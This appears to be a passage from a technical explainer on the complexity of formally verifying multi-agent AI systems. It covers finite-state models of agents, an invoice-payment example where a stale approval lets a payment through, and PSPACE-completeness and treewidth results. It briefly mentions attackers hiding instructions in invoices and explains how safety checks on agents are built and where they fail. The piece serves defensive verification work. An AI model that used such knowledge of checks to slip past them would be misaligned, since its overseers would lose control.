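# The complexity of verifying AI agent systems as agents are added, and when a tree-like communication graph helps

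## Agents as communicating machines, and what it means to verify them

A multi-agent AI system is a group of programs, most of which run on a language model, that send each other messages and act on the world through tools such as a browser, a database or a bank's payment interface. To verify such a system is to prove that no possible joint run of its agents reaches a state that its operators have forbidden. Unlike testing, which covers only the runs somebody tried, a proof has to cover every possible run, and the number of possible runs grows very fast as agents are added. Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how the time and memory needed for such a proof grow with that number.

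Engineers developed these methods for circuits and network protocols, before language models existed. The methods work on a mathematical model of the system, which anyone can build by hand for a small case.

### An invoice-paying system as a set of machines

Suppose a company lets agents pay its invoices. An orchestrator hands invoices to several workers and passes on corrections when a supplier amends one. Each worker reads its invoice, asks for approval, and sends the money if the answer is yes. An approver, either a clerk or another program, answers the requests. The company's one rule is that no payment goes out without approval.

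A finite-state machine models each agent as a list of conditions it can be in (its local states) and a list of moves between them. A worker needs eight local states.

| Local state of a worker | Moves out of it |
|---|---|
| idle | receives an invoice → reading |
| reading | requests approval → waiting; gives up → idle |
| waiting | receives yes → cleared; receives no → reading; receives a correction → waiting, outdated |
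| waiting, outdated | receives yes → cleared, outdated; receives no → reading |
| cleared | pays → paid; gives up → idle; receives a correction → cleared, outdated |
| cleared, outdated | pays → paid, outdated; gives up → idle |
| paid | finishes → idle |
| paid, outdated | none |

A correction that arrives in any other state changes nothing. The word "outdated" indicates that the invoice has changed since the worker asked for approval. The worker's own program doesn't record this, so the modeller adds it. The company's rule depends on whether approval for this invoice came first, and a machine's state has to include any history the rule depends on.

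The other two machines are smaller. With n workers, the approver has n + 1 local states, since it is either free or reviewing a request from a particular worker. The orchestrator also has n + 1, since it is either open or holding a correction for a particular worker. Messages pass by handshake, meaning the sender and receiver change state at the same moment while the other machines stay in their current states. Real systems often let messages wait in queues, which adds other difficulties.

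The language model's output decides what the worker does next at "reading" and "cleared". That output could be any text, but the software around the model turns it into one of a few permitted actions and rejects anything else, so a worker that tries to pay while still reading gets an error from the payment tool. The finite model therefore replaces the language model with a nondeterministic choice, in which every permitted action is possible every time. A proof about the finite model then holds whatever the language model writes, even if an attacker has hidden instructions in an invoice, provided the software enforces the list of permitted actions.

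Leaving out probabilities can cause false alarms, because the check may find a violation that depends on a choice the language model would almost never make. *ProbGuard* (2025) instead models an agent as a stochastic transition system, in which moves have probabilities. That suits a monitor that has to estimate how likely a violation is, but a proof that a violation is impossible needs only the list of possible moves.

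### Runs, bad states and the search for them

The global state is the combination of all the agents' local states at one moment, for example "orchestrator open, worker idle, approver free". A run is a sequence of global states, each following from the last by one permitted move. A safety property requires that certain bad states never occur. Here, the bad states are those in which any worker is in the local state "paid, outdated". If a system can violate a safety property, it does so in some finite run. Checking safety therefore means checking reachability, which is whether any run leads from the start to a given set of global states.

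In the invoice system one does, even with a single worker:

1. The orchestrator hands over an invoice, and the worker is reading.
2. The worker requests approval and waits, while the approver reviews.
3. The supplier amends the invoice, so the orchestrator now holds a correction.
4. The orchestrator passes the correction on. The worker is now in "waiting, outdated".
5. The approver, who has seen only the first version, answers yes.
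6. The worker pays.

Six moves, and the company has paid an invoice that nobody approved in its final form. No agent broke its own rules. Now leave the worker exactly as it is and take away the orchestrator's ability to pass on corrections. The outdated states become unreachable and the property holds. Whether this worker is safe depends on what stands next to it, so in general the check has to look at the agents together. (A repair inside the worker is possible too. If the payment tool compares the invoice with the approved version and refuses a mismatch, no move leads into the bad state, whatever the orchestrator does.)

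Model checking means deciding by algorithm whether every run of a model satisfies a formal property. For safety properties, the simplest algorithm is a search. It starts from the initial global state, adds every global state that one move can produce, and repeats this from each new state. If the search finds a bad state, the path to it is a counterexample, like the six moves above. If it runs out of new states without finding a bad one, the property holds for every run, including runs that never end. The search must stop because the number of global states is finite.

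Verifying a system of agents differs from checking a single agent's plan, an easier task that is also called verification. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines verification for a plan, which is a finite sequence of actions that either satisfies a formula or does not. The formula is written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens before, after or always. Checking one plan takes little computation, since a program can work through the sequence and evaluate the formula as it goes. Verifying the system takes much more, because the check must cover every sequence that several agents could jointly produce, in every order in which their moves could interleave.

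### A published model of the same kind

Allegrini and co-authors (2025) built a framework of this type for current agent systems. Its first half models a host agent, the program that interacts with the user. The host agent clarifies what the user wants and looks up suitable outside agents and tools in a registry. A language model splits the job into sub-tasks and arranges them in a graph whose arrows show which sub-tasks must wait for others. An orchestrator schedules the sub-tasks, a communication layer sends them out, and the host agent assembles the results into a reply.

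The second half follows a single sub-task through eleven local states. A new sub-task starts as created, waits if it depends on others, and becomes ready. It then goes through dispatching if an outside agent will do the work, or straight to in progress if not. It then either completes or fails. After a failure, the system may schedule a retry, select a fallback or give up with a permanent error. A user can also cancel the sub-task. The current state and the next event together determine the next state, so the transition rule is deterministic. However, the next event, such as a timeout, a failure signal or the arrival of a result, is unpredictable. A proof can treat this unpredictability in the same way as the free choice in the invoice system.

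Allegrini and co-authors wrote down 30 properties in temporal logic, 16 for the host agent and 14 for the sub-task. The one closest to the payment rule requires that the host agent call an outside entity only if that entity has passed validation:

AG (invoke(E) → validated(E))

"AG" means "in every state of every run". The analysis assumes that a validation module exists and works correctly, so the property constrains only the order of events, not the quality of the validation. Another property allows a sub-task to become completed only if it was in progress just before, so the model must again store a little history. Several of the rest are liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens, such as a reply to every user request. A liveness violation can be an endless run in which the good thing never happens, so searching for a bad state is not enough to find one.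 The framework provides the models and the properties, but leaves automatic extraction of such models from program code to future work.

### State explosion

A machine with eleven local states is small. Ten sub-tasks, each with its own copy of the machine, have 11¹⁰ combinations of local states, about 26 billion. The dependencies between sub-tasks rule out many of these combinations, but a checker still has to work out which ones.

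The invoice system behaves the same way. With three workers it has 8³ × 4 × 4 = 8,192 global states, which a laptop can examine immediately. With ten workers it has 8¹⁰ × 11 × 11, or about 130 billion. In general, n agents with k local states each have kⁿ global states, and this growth is called state explosion. Ten agents with 20 local states each have 20¹⁰ global states, about 10¹³, and a program that examined a million per second would need about four months. Each additional agent multiplies that time by 20, to six and a half years for eleven agents and 130 years for twelve, so a computer twenty times as fast could handle only one more agent in the same time.

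These products are upper bounds, since many combinations never occur in any run. Good model checkers also avoid listing states one by one, by handling large sets of them as single formulas or by skipping orderings that make no difference. These methods can handle far larger systems than plain enumeration can, though no known method avoids the growth in every case. More detailed models can become hard to check with only a few agents. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) covers agents that move on a grid and must not collide. Checking the joint model directly was tractable for three agents and gave a collision probability of 0.10%. For larger teams, the method breaks the problem into pairs of agents and adds up the results.

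### What counts as the size of the problem

Complexity theory measures the time or memory a problem requires relative to the size of its input. Here the input is the agents' descriptions, so its size is the sum of their lengths. Ten agents with 20 local states each have 200 local states in total, which fit on a few pages along with the agents' moves. Adding another such agent adds one description of about the same length to the input but multiplies the number of global states by 20.

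If the input is instead taken to be the complete graph of global states, the search described above takes time roughly proportional to the size of its input, and verification counts as easy. The same search still takes four months for ten agents, because the graph grows exponentially with the number of agents. A claim of "polynomial-time verification" for agents therefore has to be checked for what the polynomial is in. Verification in time polynomial in the number of global states is no achievement, since this search already does that.

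The same problem arises in game-like models, where several agents choose actions at once. A table of outcomes needs a row for every combination of choices, so the input is exponential in the number of agents. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (2025) points out that this makes upper bounds less meaningful, because an algorithm that uses memory polynomial in the size of such an input could take doubly exponential time in the number of agents. The paper instead uses a model in which only a fixed number b of agents choose at any one state, which keeps the description short.

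Careless modelling can also hide the state explosion inside a single agent. If the orchestrator had to track whether a request was pending for each of ten workers, it would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 local states for that alone, and each new worker would double the size of its description. The usual fix is to represent each yes-or-no fact as its own small machine.

### P, NP and PSPACE

Complexity theorists classify problems by the resources needed to solve them. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. Finding a path through a graph is in P when the input lists the whole graph.

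NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one that quickly. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group means looking at 44,850 pairs, which a computer can do quickly. No known method finds such a group significantly faster than trying all the groups.

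PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Every problem in P is also in PSPACE because, as Quanta Magazine's *For Algorithms, a Little Memory Outweighs a Lot of Time* (2025) explains, a fast algorithm doesn't run long enough to fill much memory. Every problem in NP is in PSPACE as well, since an algorithm can try the candidate solutions one after another, reusing the same memory for each.

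A problem is PSPACE-hard if every problem in PSPACE translates into it in polynomial time, and PSPACE-complete if it is also in PSPACE. A polynomial-time algorithm for any PSPACE-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in PSPACE.

Checking the invoice system resembles a problem in NP because anyone can quickly verify the six-move violating run by replaying it. But some systems have no short violating run. For instance, agents can act as the digits of a binary counter and reach the bad state only when the counter is full. With n digits, this takes about 2ⁿ steps, so replaying the run is no longer a quick check.

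Almost all complexity theorists believe that P and PSPACE are different, but nobody has proved it. Any claim that a PSPACE-complete problem has no polynomial-time algorithm therefore depends on that assumption. The best recent advance is still far from a proof. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) shows that a standard type of abstract computer can redo any computation of t steps using memory proportional to only about the square root of t. The previous best bound, which had stood for 50 years, was barely below t. The new result implies that some problems solvable in linear memory need nearly quadratic time. Separating P from PSPACE would require proving that some problem in PSPACE needs more than polynomial time.

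AI has not yet closed the gap either. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that had been open since the 1970s. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), judged that the result supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes. P versus NP was still open in early December. A proof that P ≠ NP would also prove P ≠ PSPACE, because NP lies inside PSPACE. Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96% and did not rule out a proof within weeks.

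He had lowered that figure earlier in the year, when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the basic NP-complete problem of satisfying a Boolean formula needs exponential time in the number of variables. Much of the older work on tree-like graphs used the hypothesis to argue that certain algorithms were the best possible, and those arguments no longer hold. PSPACE-completeness doesn't depend on the hypothesis, so the refutation doesn't affect it.

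### A claim in two parts

A tempting claim about agent systems is that checking safety is PSPACE-complete when the number of agents is part of the input, but takes polynomial time when the communication graph has bounded treewidth. The communication graph has a node for each agent and an edge between any two agents that exchange information directly. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree, and trees have treewidth 1.

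The first statement is a classical theorem, but the second is wrong as it stands, assuming that P and PSPACE differ. Although many hard graph problems do become easy when the graph is close to a tree, the second statement fails for runs of unlimited length even when the agents are arranged in a line and each talks only to its neighbours. Versions of it do hold under further restrictions, such as a limit on the number of steps or on how often each agent interacts with others.

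## Why exhaustive checking is PSPACE-complete when the number of agents can grow

A search through the global states of a system has to remember every state it has visited. For ten agents with 20 local states each, that can mean 10¹³ states. A different algorithm does the same job in less than a kilobyte of memory. It is far too slow to use, but it needs only polynomial memory, so checking safety is in PSPACE. To prove PSPACE-hardness, we take any computation that uses polynomial memory and construct a system of agents that carries it out. Anyone who could check such systems quickly could then predict the computation's outcome without running it.

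### Checking safety in less than a kilobyte

Suppose an algorithm could guess. It starts at the initial global state, guesses a permitted move, overwrites the old state with the new one and adds one to a step counter. Then it tests whether the new state is bad, and if not, it guesses again. It keeps no record of earlier states, so it needs the counter to avoid looping forever. A shortest run to a bad state never visits the same global state twice, because cutting out the loop would give a shorter run. With n agents of 20 local states each, such a run has fewer than 20ⁿ steps, so the algorithm can stop when the counter reaches 20ⁿ. Some sequence of guesses finds a bad state exactly when one is reachable.

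Each agent's local state is one of 20 and fits in five bits, so the global state of ten agents takes 50 bits. The algorithm also needs 44 bits for the counter and another 50 for a second global state while it works out a move, for a total of 144. An eleventh agent adds only about 15 bits.

Real computers can't guess, but Walter Savitch showed in 1970 that an algorithm can do without guessing if it uses roughly the square of the memory. His method decides whether a run of at most 2ⁱ steps leads from a global state s to a global state t. It tries every global state m as the halfway point. For each m, it checks whether a run of at most 2ⁱ⁻¹ steps leads from s to m and then, reusing the same memory, whether one leads from m to t. It splits each half the same way until only single steps remain, which it looks up in the agents' lists of moves.

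For ten agents, 44 halvings are enough, because 20¹⁰ is less than 2⁴⁴. The method stores three global states at each level, which take 150 bits, so it needs 6,600 bits in total plus some bookkeeping. But it is very slow. With 20¹⁰ midpoints to try at each of 44 levels, it may have to test about 10⁵⁸⁶ single steps, whereas the plain search visits 10¹³ states.

To check safety, the algorithm tests each bad state in turn for reachability and declares the system safe if none can be reached. The memory it needs grows with the square of the number of agents, which is polynomial, so the problem is in PSPACE.

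### Kozen's theorem as a question about agents

A finite automaton reads a word letter by letter, changes state at each letter, and accepts the word if it finishes in an accepting state. Dexter Kozen proved in 1977 that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether there is a word that every automaton in a given list accepts. For one automaton this is a simple path search, and the problem becomes hard because the list can be arbitrarily long.

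Kozen's problem becomes a safety question in three steps:

1. Turn each automaton into an agent with the same states and moves.
2. Turn each letter into a message. A dispatcher broadcasts messages in any order it likes, and all the agents react to each one in the same step.
3. Declare a global state bad if every agent is in an accepting state.

A word that all the automata accept now corresponds to a run that violates the safety property, so the system is safe exactly when no such word exists. The translation takes nearly linear time in the size of the input. A polynomial-time safety check would therefore solve Kozen's problem in polynomial time, and with it every problem in PSPACE. The agents in this construction are deterministic, and the only nondeterminism is in the order of the dispatcher's messages.

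In this version the bad condition involves every agent at once, while the rule in the invoice system concerned a single worker's payment. Adding a "close" message lets us express the condition through one agent's local state. An agent can react to "close" only from an accepting state, and a broadcast can go out only if every agent can react to it. The dispatcher moves to a local state called "paid" when it sends "close", and the property forbids only that state.

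A case small enough to follow by hand has a single message, "tick", and three agents that count ticks modulo 2, 3 and 5. The agent that counts modulo 5 has local states 0 to 4 and returns to 0 after 4. The bad state is the one in which every agent is at its highest number.

| Ticks sent | Counter modulo 2 | Counter modulo 3 | Counter modulo 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
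| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 14 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 29 | 1 | 2 | 4 (bad state) |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any two of the agents reach their highest numbers together within 14 ticks, but all three first do so after 29 ticks, one tick before their 30-tick joint cycle restarts. The three agents have 10 local states in total. Ten agents that count modulo the first ten primes have 129 local states in total, and they first reach the bad state after 6,469,693,229 ticks.

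With only one kind of message, a run is just a number, and a proposed number is easy to check. Ten divisions confirm 6,469,693,229, for example. The one-message problem is therefore in NP. With several kinds of message, a run is a sequence, and two kinds are enough to make the problem PSPACE-complete. *A Parametric Analysis of the State-Explosion Problem in Model Checking* (Demri, Laroussinie and Schnoebelen, 2005) shows this by encoding each message of a larger alphabet as a string of zeros and ones.

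### Why agents can act as a computer's memory

A construction in the same paper, similar to the one behind Kozen's theorem, shows why the problem is PSPACE-hard. It starts from a Turing machine, the standard abstract computer. This has a tape of squares with one symbol on each, a head at one square, a control state, and a finite list of rules. A typical rule is "in control state q, on reading a, write b, move right and go to control state r". For every problem in PSPACE, some Turing machine solves it using a number of squares polynomial in the length of the input.

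If the Turing machine uses p squares, the system has p + 2 agents. Each square has an agent whose local state is the symbol on that square. Another agent stores the position of the head, and the last stores the control state. Each message has the form "apply rule t at square i" and can be sent only if every agent can react to it. The control agent can react only if it is in the state the rule requires, and the position agent only if the head is at square i. The agent for square i can react only if it has the symbol the rule reads, which it then replaces with the symbol the rule writes. The agents for the other squares accept the message and stay as they are.

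Every sequence of messages that goes through then matches a correct computation of the Turing machine, step by step. If the bad state is the one in which the control agent reaches "accept", the system is unsafe exactly when the machine accepts its input, so checking safety means determining whether the machine accepts. Each agent is simple, and an agent for a square only stores a symbol and swaps it on request, but a long enough row of them can serve as the memory of a general-purpose computer.

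Demri and colleagues show that the problem is just as hard when agents use handshakes, like those in the invoice system, instead of broadcasts. They replace each broadcast with a relay. A controller passes the message to the first agent, which passes it to the second, and so on until the last agent passes it back to the controller, which can then start the next relay. With n agents, this makes runs n + 1 times as long but doesn't change the answer. The relay's communication graph is a ring, and the problem is just as hard even when the agents form a line.

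### Long formulas and large systems

Demri and colleagues describe the PSPACE-completeness of reachability in composed systems as folklore, meaning that specialists knew it before anyone wrote out a full proof. It is easily confused with Sistla and Clarke's 1985 theorem that model checking is PSPACE-complete for linear temporal logic, a notation for properties of single runs. In their theorem, the difficulty comes from the formula. An algorithm published by Lichtenstein and Pnueli the same year takes time proportional to the size of the model times 2 to the power of the formula's length. A rule such as "no payment without approval" is short, so the exponential factor stays small. The other factor, the size of the model, is the number of global states.

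Program complexity measures how hard checking becomes as the system grows while the formula stays fixed. Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper showed in 2000 that it is PSPACE-complete for composed systems, so writing shorter and simpler safety rules doesn't remove the hardness.

Liveness properties are no harder to check. In a finite system, an endless violating run must reach some global state and later return to it, and deciding whether such a state exists is also PSPACE-complete. It is harder to decide whether two composed systems are bisimilar, meaning that each can match the other's moves step for step. That problem is complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Opposing goals and unbounded message queues also make verification harder.

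### If the number of agents is fixed

The hardness proof needs as many agents as the computation uses units of memory, so it may not apply to a company that will only ever run three agents.

Let k be the number of agents and N the total length of their descriptions. The system has at most Nᵏ global states, so for any fixed k a plain search runs in polynomial time, but the degree of the polynomial grows with k. Doubling the number of local states in each agent multiplies the number of global states by 8 in a system of three agents and by 1,024 in a system of ten.

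Some problems of this form have a better algorithm, whose running time grows explosively only with the parameter. An example is vertex cover, which asks for k nodes that together touch every edge of a graph. A graph of 1,000 nodes has about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten nodes to try. But any uncovered edge must have one of its two ends in the solution, so an algorithm can pick such an edge, try both ends and repeat. After ten rounds it has at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases, each requiring a quick pass over the graph. Problems with an algorithm that takes time f(k)·Nᶜ, where f is any computable function and the exponent c doesn't depend on k, are called fixed-parameter tractable, and their class is called FPT. If checking k agents were in FPT, a few very detailed agents would not be very hard to check.

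It almost certainly isn't. Demri and colleagues proved that, with k as the parameter, reachability is exactly as hard as deciding whether a nondeterministic Turing machine can accept using at most k tape squares. Above FPT lies a ladder of classes:

FPT ⊆ W[1] ⊆ W[2] ⊆ … ⊆ W[SAT] ⊆ AW[1] ⊆ AW[SAT] ⊆ AW[P] ⊆ XP

A W[1]-hard problem is considered unlikely to be fixed-parameter tractable (FPT), much as an NP-hard problem is considered unlikely to be solvable in polynomial time. Checking k agents is hard for AW[SAT], a class much higher than W[1] in the hierarchy. The result still holds for deterministic agents, for two kinds of message, and for handshakes instead of broadcasts. If the number of steps is also a parameter, the problem drops to W[1], but it is still outside FPT unless the two classes are equal.

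Even the lowest of these classes is out of reach, because a system of agents can encode the clique problem, such as the search for 300 mutual friends on Facebook. Give the system 300 agents, each of which can settle on one user, and one more agent, a clerk, that works through the 44,850 pairs of agents in order. For each pair, the clerk has to broadcast a friendship, such as "agent 5 has Ana, agent 9 has Ben, and they are friends". An agent that hasn't settled yet takes the name it receives. If an agent has already settled on somebody else, it can't react, and the message is blocked. The clerk reaches its final state only if the agents have settled on 300 mutual friends. So k + 1 agents are enough to search for a clique of size k, and a check that took time f(k)·Nᶜ would put the clique problem in FPT. Since that problem is complete for W[1], FPT and W[1] would then be equal.

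All of this is conditional, because a proof that checking agents isn't in FPT would also prove P ≠ PSPACE. If P were equal to PSPACE, checking any number of agents would take polynomial time, so the problem would be in FPT. The exception is deciding whether two systems of k agents are bisimilar. This problem is complete for XP, which is known to differ from FPT, so no algorithm can solve it in time f(k)·Nᶜ, whether or not P equals PSPACE.

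### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Even if no fixed exponent is enough, the exponent might grow much more slowly than k. A check that took N to the power √k would handle 100 agents in the time plain search takes for ten. Until October 2026 complexity theorists had an argument against such slow growth. It rested on the exact form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis: for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT (satisfiability with three entries per clause) needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on formulas with n variables. If the hypothesis were true, no algorithm could find a clique of size k in an n-node graph in time f(k)·n^o(k), where o(k) stands for any function that grows more slowly than k, such as √k (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). The same limit would apply to checking k agents, by the translation with the clerk.

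OpenAI's refutation, released on 26 October 2026, is an algorithm that decides satisfiability, and even counts the solutions, for formulas with n variables and m clauses of any fixed length in time

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that a month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof.

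The exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, as refuting the hypothesis requires, but extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms and the hidden constant set to 1, it still equals n at 65,536 variables and falls to half of n only at 2²⁵⁶ variables, or about 10⁷⁷. The published algorithm needs even larger inputs to show a gain. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the parameters from OpenAI's paper to calculate the input size below which the algorithm is just exhaustive search. This size is 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses for the version that reaches the stated bound, and 2 to the power of ten billion variables for the version in the main text of OpenAI's paper. The algorithm therefore tries all the assignments on any formula that fits into a computer.

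The new algorithm will not speed up any tool that checks agents by calling a satisfiability solver. It does remove the premise of the proof that k agents cannot be checked in N^o(k) time, but the conclusion may still be true, and nobody has derived a faster check for agents from the algorithm. The speed-up carries over only to problems that translate into formulas with few variables. Computational Complexity notes that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because the translation uses too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) finds a similar obstacle when a solution has to be a connected set of nodes, since the natural encoding needs about n log n variables and the saving is too small to make up for that. The obstacle is much larger for agents, because a violating run can have exponentially many steps, so a formula that describes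 it step by step can have exponentially many variables.

### Replacement hypotheses

Several weaker assumptions can partly replace the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). In 1990, Stearns and Hunt conjectured that satisfiability for formulas of length L can't be solved in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithm isn't that fast, so it doesn't refute their Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH). In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show that many of the old lower bounds follow from SH with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. For instance, where ETH ruled out time 2^o(√n), SH rules out 2^O(n^(1/2−ε)).

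The loss matters when two exponents differ only by a logarithmic factor. One example is colouring a graph of treewidth t with as few colours as possible so that neighbours differ. The Exponential Time Hypothesis rules out any algorithm with an exponential factor of 2^o(t log t). The Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out only 2^O(t^(1−ε)), so an algorithm with a factor of 2ᵗ remains possible. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, recovers the t log t bound by assuming that FPT and W[1] differ, but only for algorithms where one can compute how large t must be before a given saving sets in.

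Szeider has proposed a hypothesis that restores the old bound for the clique problem, and so for agents. Given a graph whose nodes form a grid of k rows and k columns, the task is to find a clique with one node from each row. Trying all the choices takes kᵏ = 2^(k log k) attempts, and the hypothesis is that no algorithm can reduce the exponent to o(k log k). As Molter explains, this implies that no algorithm finds cliques of size k in time f(k)·n^o(k). The usual way to prove such an implication is to divide the rows into a few groups and treat every possible selection within a group as one node of a bigger graph. A fast algorithm for small cliques in the bigger graph would then solve the grid problem faster than the hypothesis allows. The new satisfiability algorithms aren't known to break the hypothesis, but it is only weeks old, and its main support is that nobody has found a better method.

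Without that assumption, we know much less about how the exponent grows. FPT ≠ W[1] rules out a fixed exponent, but an exponent that grows slowly with k wouldn't directly contradict it. P ≠ NP is weaker still. In a survey of these lower bounds, Lokshtanov, Marx and Saurabh point out that P ≠ NP isn't known to rule out an algorithm for cliques that takes time n^O(log log k). For a thousand agents, log log k is a little over 3.

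### Whether the remaining assumptions are still open

FPT ≠ W[1] was still a hypothesis in November 2026, when Molter relied on it. Proving it would also settle the open question of P versus NP, because FPT ≠ W[1] implies P ≠ NP, as *On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability* explains. However, the hypothesis has lost one of the arguments in its favour. If FPT and W[1] were equal, 3-SAT would have a subexponential-time algorithm, and researchers used to count that as a reason to think the classes differ. Such an algorithm now exists. It also means that M[1], a class between FPT and W[1], is equal to FPT, because a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is equivalent to FPT ≠ M[1].

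If W[1] turned out to equal FPT, the clique problem would be in FPT, but checking k agents might not be. Checking k agents is hard for AW[SAT], so it would remain outside FPT as long as AW[SAT] did not also equal FPT.

P versus PSPACE is also open. The 722 mathematical manuscripts OpenAI released in early October included a theorem that random choices add no power to algorithms that use a logarithmic amount of memory. But Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, judged that nothing in the release brought P versus NP closer to an answer. Checking agents is PSPACE-complete however these questions are resolved.

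### Hard in the worst case

If P ≠ PSPACE, every correct algorithm exceeds any given polynomial time limit on some systems. The theorem doesn't show which systems these are or how often engineers build them. The hardness proof uses systems in which each agent has its own place on a tape and the run has to follow one exact computation, a design few people would choose for a payment system.

Many real systems have regularities that a checker can use. The ten workers in the invoice system are copies of one another, so it rarely matters which of them is waiting and which is idle. A checker can record just how many workers are in each of the eight local states, which reduces the number of combinations from 8¹⁰ (about a billion) to 19,448. The approver and the orchestrator can each refer to a particular worker, so the checker also has to track the local states of the workers they refer to and whether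 both refer to the same one. With that information included, there are at most 1.7 million global states, compared with 130 billion in the full product.

Many model checkers store sets of states as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), a compressed format that is often tiny but sometimes grows exponentially. *The size of BDDs and other data structures* shows that, under standard complexity assumptions, no data structure that allows a quick test of whether a state belongs to the set can stay polynomial in size for all models and formulas.

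Reports of fast verification are consistent with PSPACE-completeness. Dantas and colleagues report that AgentProof, a checker for agent workflows, handles graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. It takes the workflow as one finite graph, written out in advance, so it does not have to build the product of many agents' local states.

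## Treewidth, and what it is for common agent arrangements

A pipeline of ten agents has as many global states as a group chat of ten, but it is easier to analyse because each agent deals directly with at most two others. If we fix what the fifth agent is doing, the first four no longer affect the last five, so we can study the two groups separately. Treewidth measures how many agents we have to fix at a time to break up a communication graph in this way. Bannach and Hecher's *Structure-Guided Automated Reasoning* traces the idea to Bertelè and Brioschi and to Halin, who found it independently in the 1970s, before Robertson and Seymour named it.

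### Bags arranged in a tree

A tree decomposition covers a graph with overlapping groups of nodes, known as bags, and arranges the bags in a tree. For a communication graph, it has to meet three conditions:

1. Every agent is in at least one bag.
2. Any two agents that communicate directly are together in at least one bag.
3. The bags that contain a given agent form a connected part of the tree.

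The width of a decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth of a graph is the smallest width of any of its decompositions. Subtracting one gives trees a treewidth of 1. A single bag containing all n agents is always a valid decomposition, so the treewidth is at most n − 1.

A tree decomposition can be pictured as a metro map, and Eppstein, in *Publications*, describes an experiment in drawing decompositions that way. Each bag is a station and each agent is a line. Agents that communicate must share a station, and no line may have gaps. A bag therefore separates the agents that appear only on one side of it from those that appear only on the other. If two such agents communicated, they would share a station, and one of their lines would have to pass through the bag.

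In a ring of five agents, A to E, each agent talks to the next and E talks to A. *SAT-Driven Exact Treewidth via Safe Separators and Structure-Aware Encodings* (Krone, 2026) describes a standard way to build the bags, which is to remove the agents one at a time. Each removed agent forms a bag with its remaining neighbours, and those neighbours are then linked to each other if they weren't already.

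| Agent to remove | Remaining neighbours | Bag | New link |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, E | {A, B, E} | B–E |
| B | C, E | {B, C, E} | C–E |
| C | D, E | {C, D, E} | none, since D and E already talk |

The last two agents, D and E, are already together in the third bag. The three bags form a line in the order of the table. E is in all three, B is in the first two, and C is in the last two, so the third condition holds. The largest bag has three agents, so the width is 2. No decomposition has a smaller width, because this graph has a cycle and only graphs without cycles have treewidth 1 or less.

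### The treewidth of common arrangements

| Arrangement | Who talks to whom | Treewidth |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | each agent to the next | 1 |
| Orchestrator with workers | the orchestrator to every worker | 1 |
| Hierarchy | each agent to its manager and its subordinates | 1 |
| Ring | each agent to the next, and the last to the first | 2 |
| Invoice system with two or more workers | the orchestrator and the approver to every worker | 2 |
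| Teams of m agents whose leads form a hierarchy | everyone within a team, and the leads along the hierarchy | m − 1 |
| k-by-k grid | each agent to its neighbours in the row and column | k |
| Group chat of n agents | everyone to everyone | n − 1 |

(The team row assumes at least two agents per team, and the grid row assumes k is at least 2.)

The invoice system's graph is not quite a tree, because the orchestrator, one worker, the approver and a second worker form a cycle. Each bag contains the orchestrator, the approver and one worker.

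If we number the agents in the grid row by row and let each bag hold k + 1 consecutive agents, every communicating pair shares some bag, because the numbers of neighbours differ by 1 within a row and by k within a column. This gives width k, which is the best possible. Making the grid longer doesn't change the treewidth. *Courcelle's Theorem in Truly Linear FPT* (Korhonen, Lokshtanov and Saurabh, 2026) uses this fact for a k-by-n grid with n at least 8k.

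In a group chat, every decomposition has a bag that contains all the agents. Putting relay agents between the members doesn't make the largest bag any smaller. *What do bags of decompositions represent?* explains that if we replace each link among t fully connected nodes with a path through a hundred new nodes, every decomposition still has a bag of size at least t. The same essay warns against thinking of bags as local groups, because agents can share a bag even when they are far apart in the graph, as B and E do in the ring.

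### Checking a single moment

Low treewidth is useful because an algorithm can work through the bags one by one and discard most of the information from earlier bags. The simplest case concerns the agents' local states at a single moment. Suppose each pair of communicating agents has a rule that lists which local states they can be in at the same time. In the invoice system, for instance, the approver can be reviewing worker 3's request only while worker 3 is waiting. The algorithm must then decide whether any combination of local states obeys every rule and includes a bad state.

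If the rules hold throughout every run, a "no" answer proves that the system is safe, but a "yes" answer doesn't prove that it is unsafe, because the system may never reach the combination in any run.

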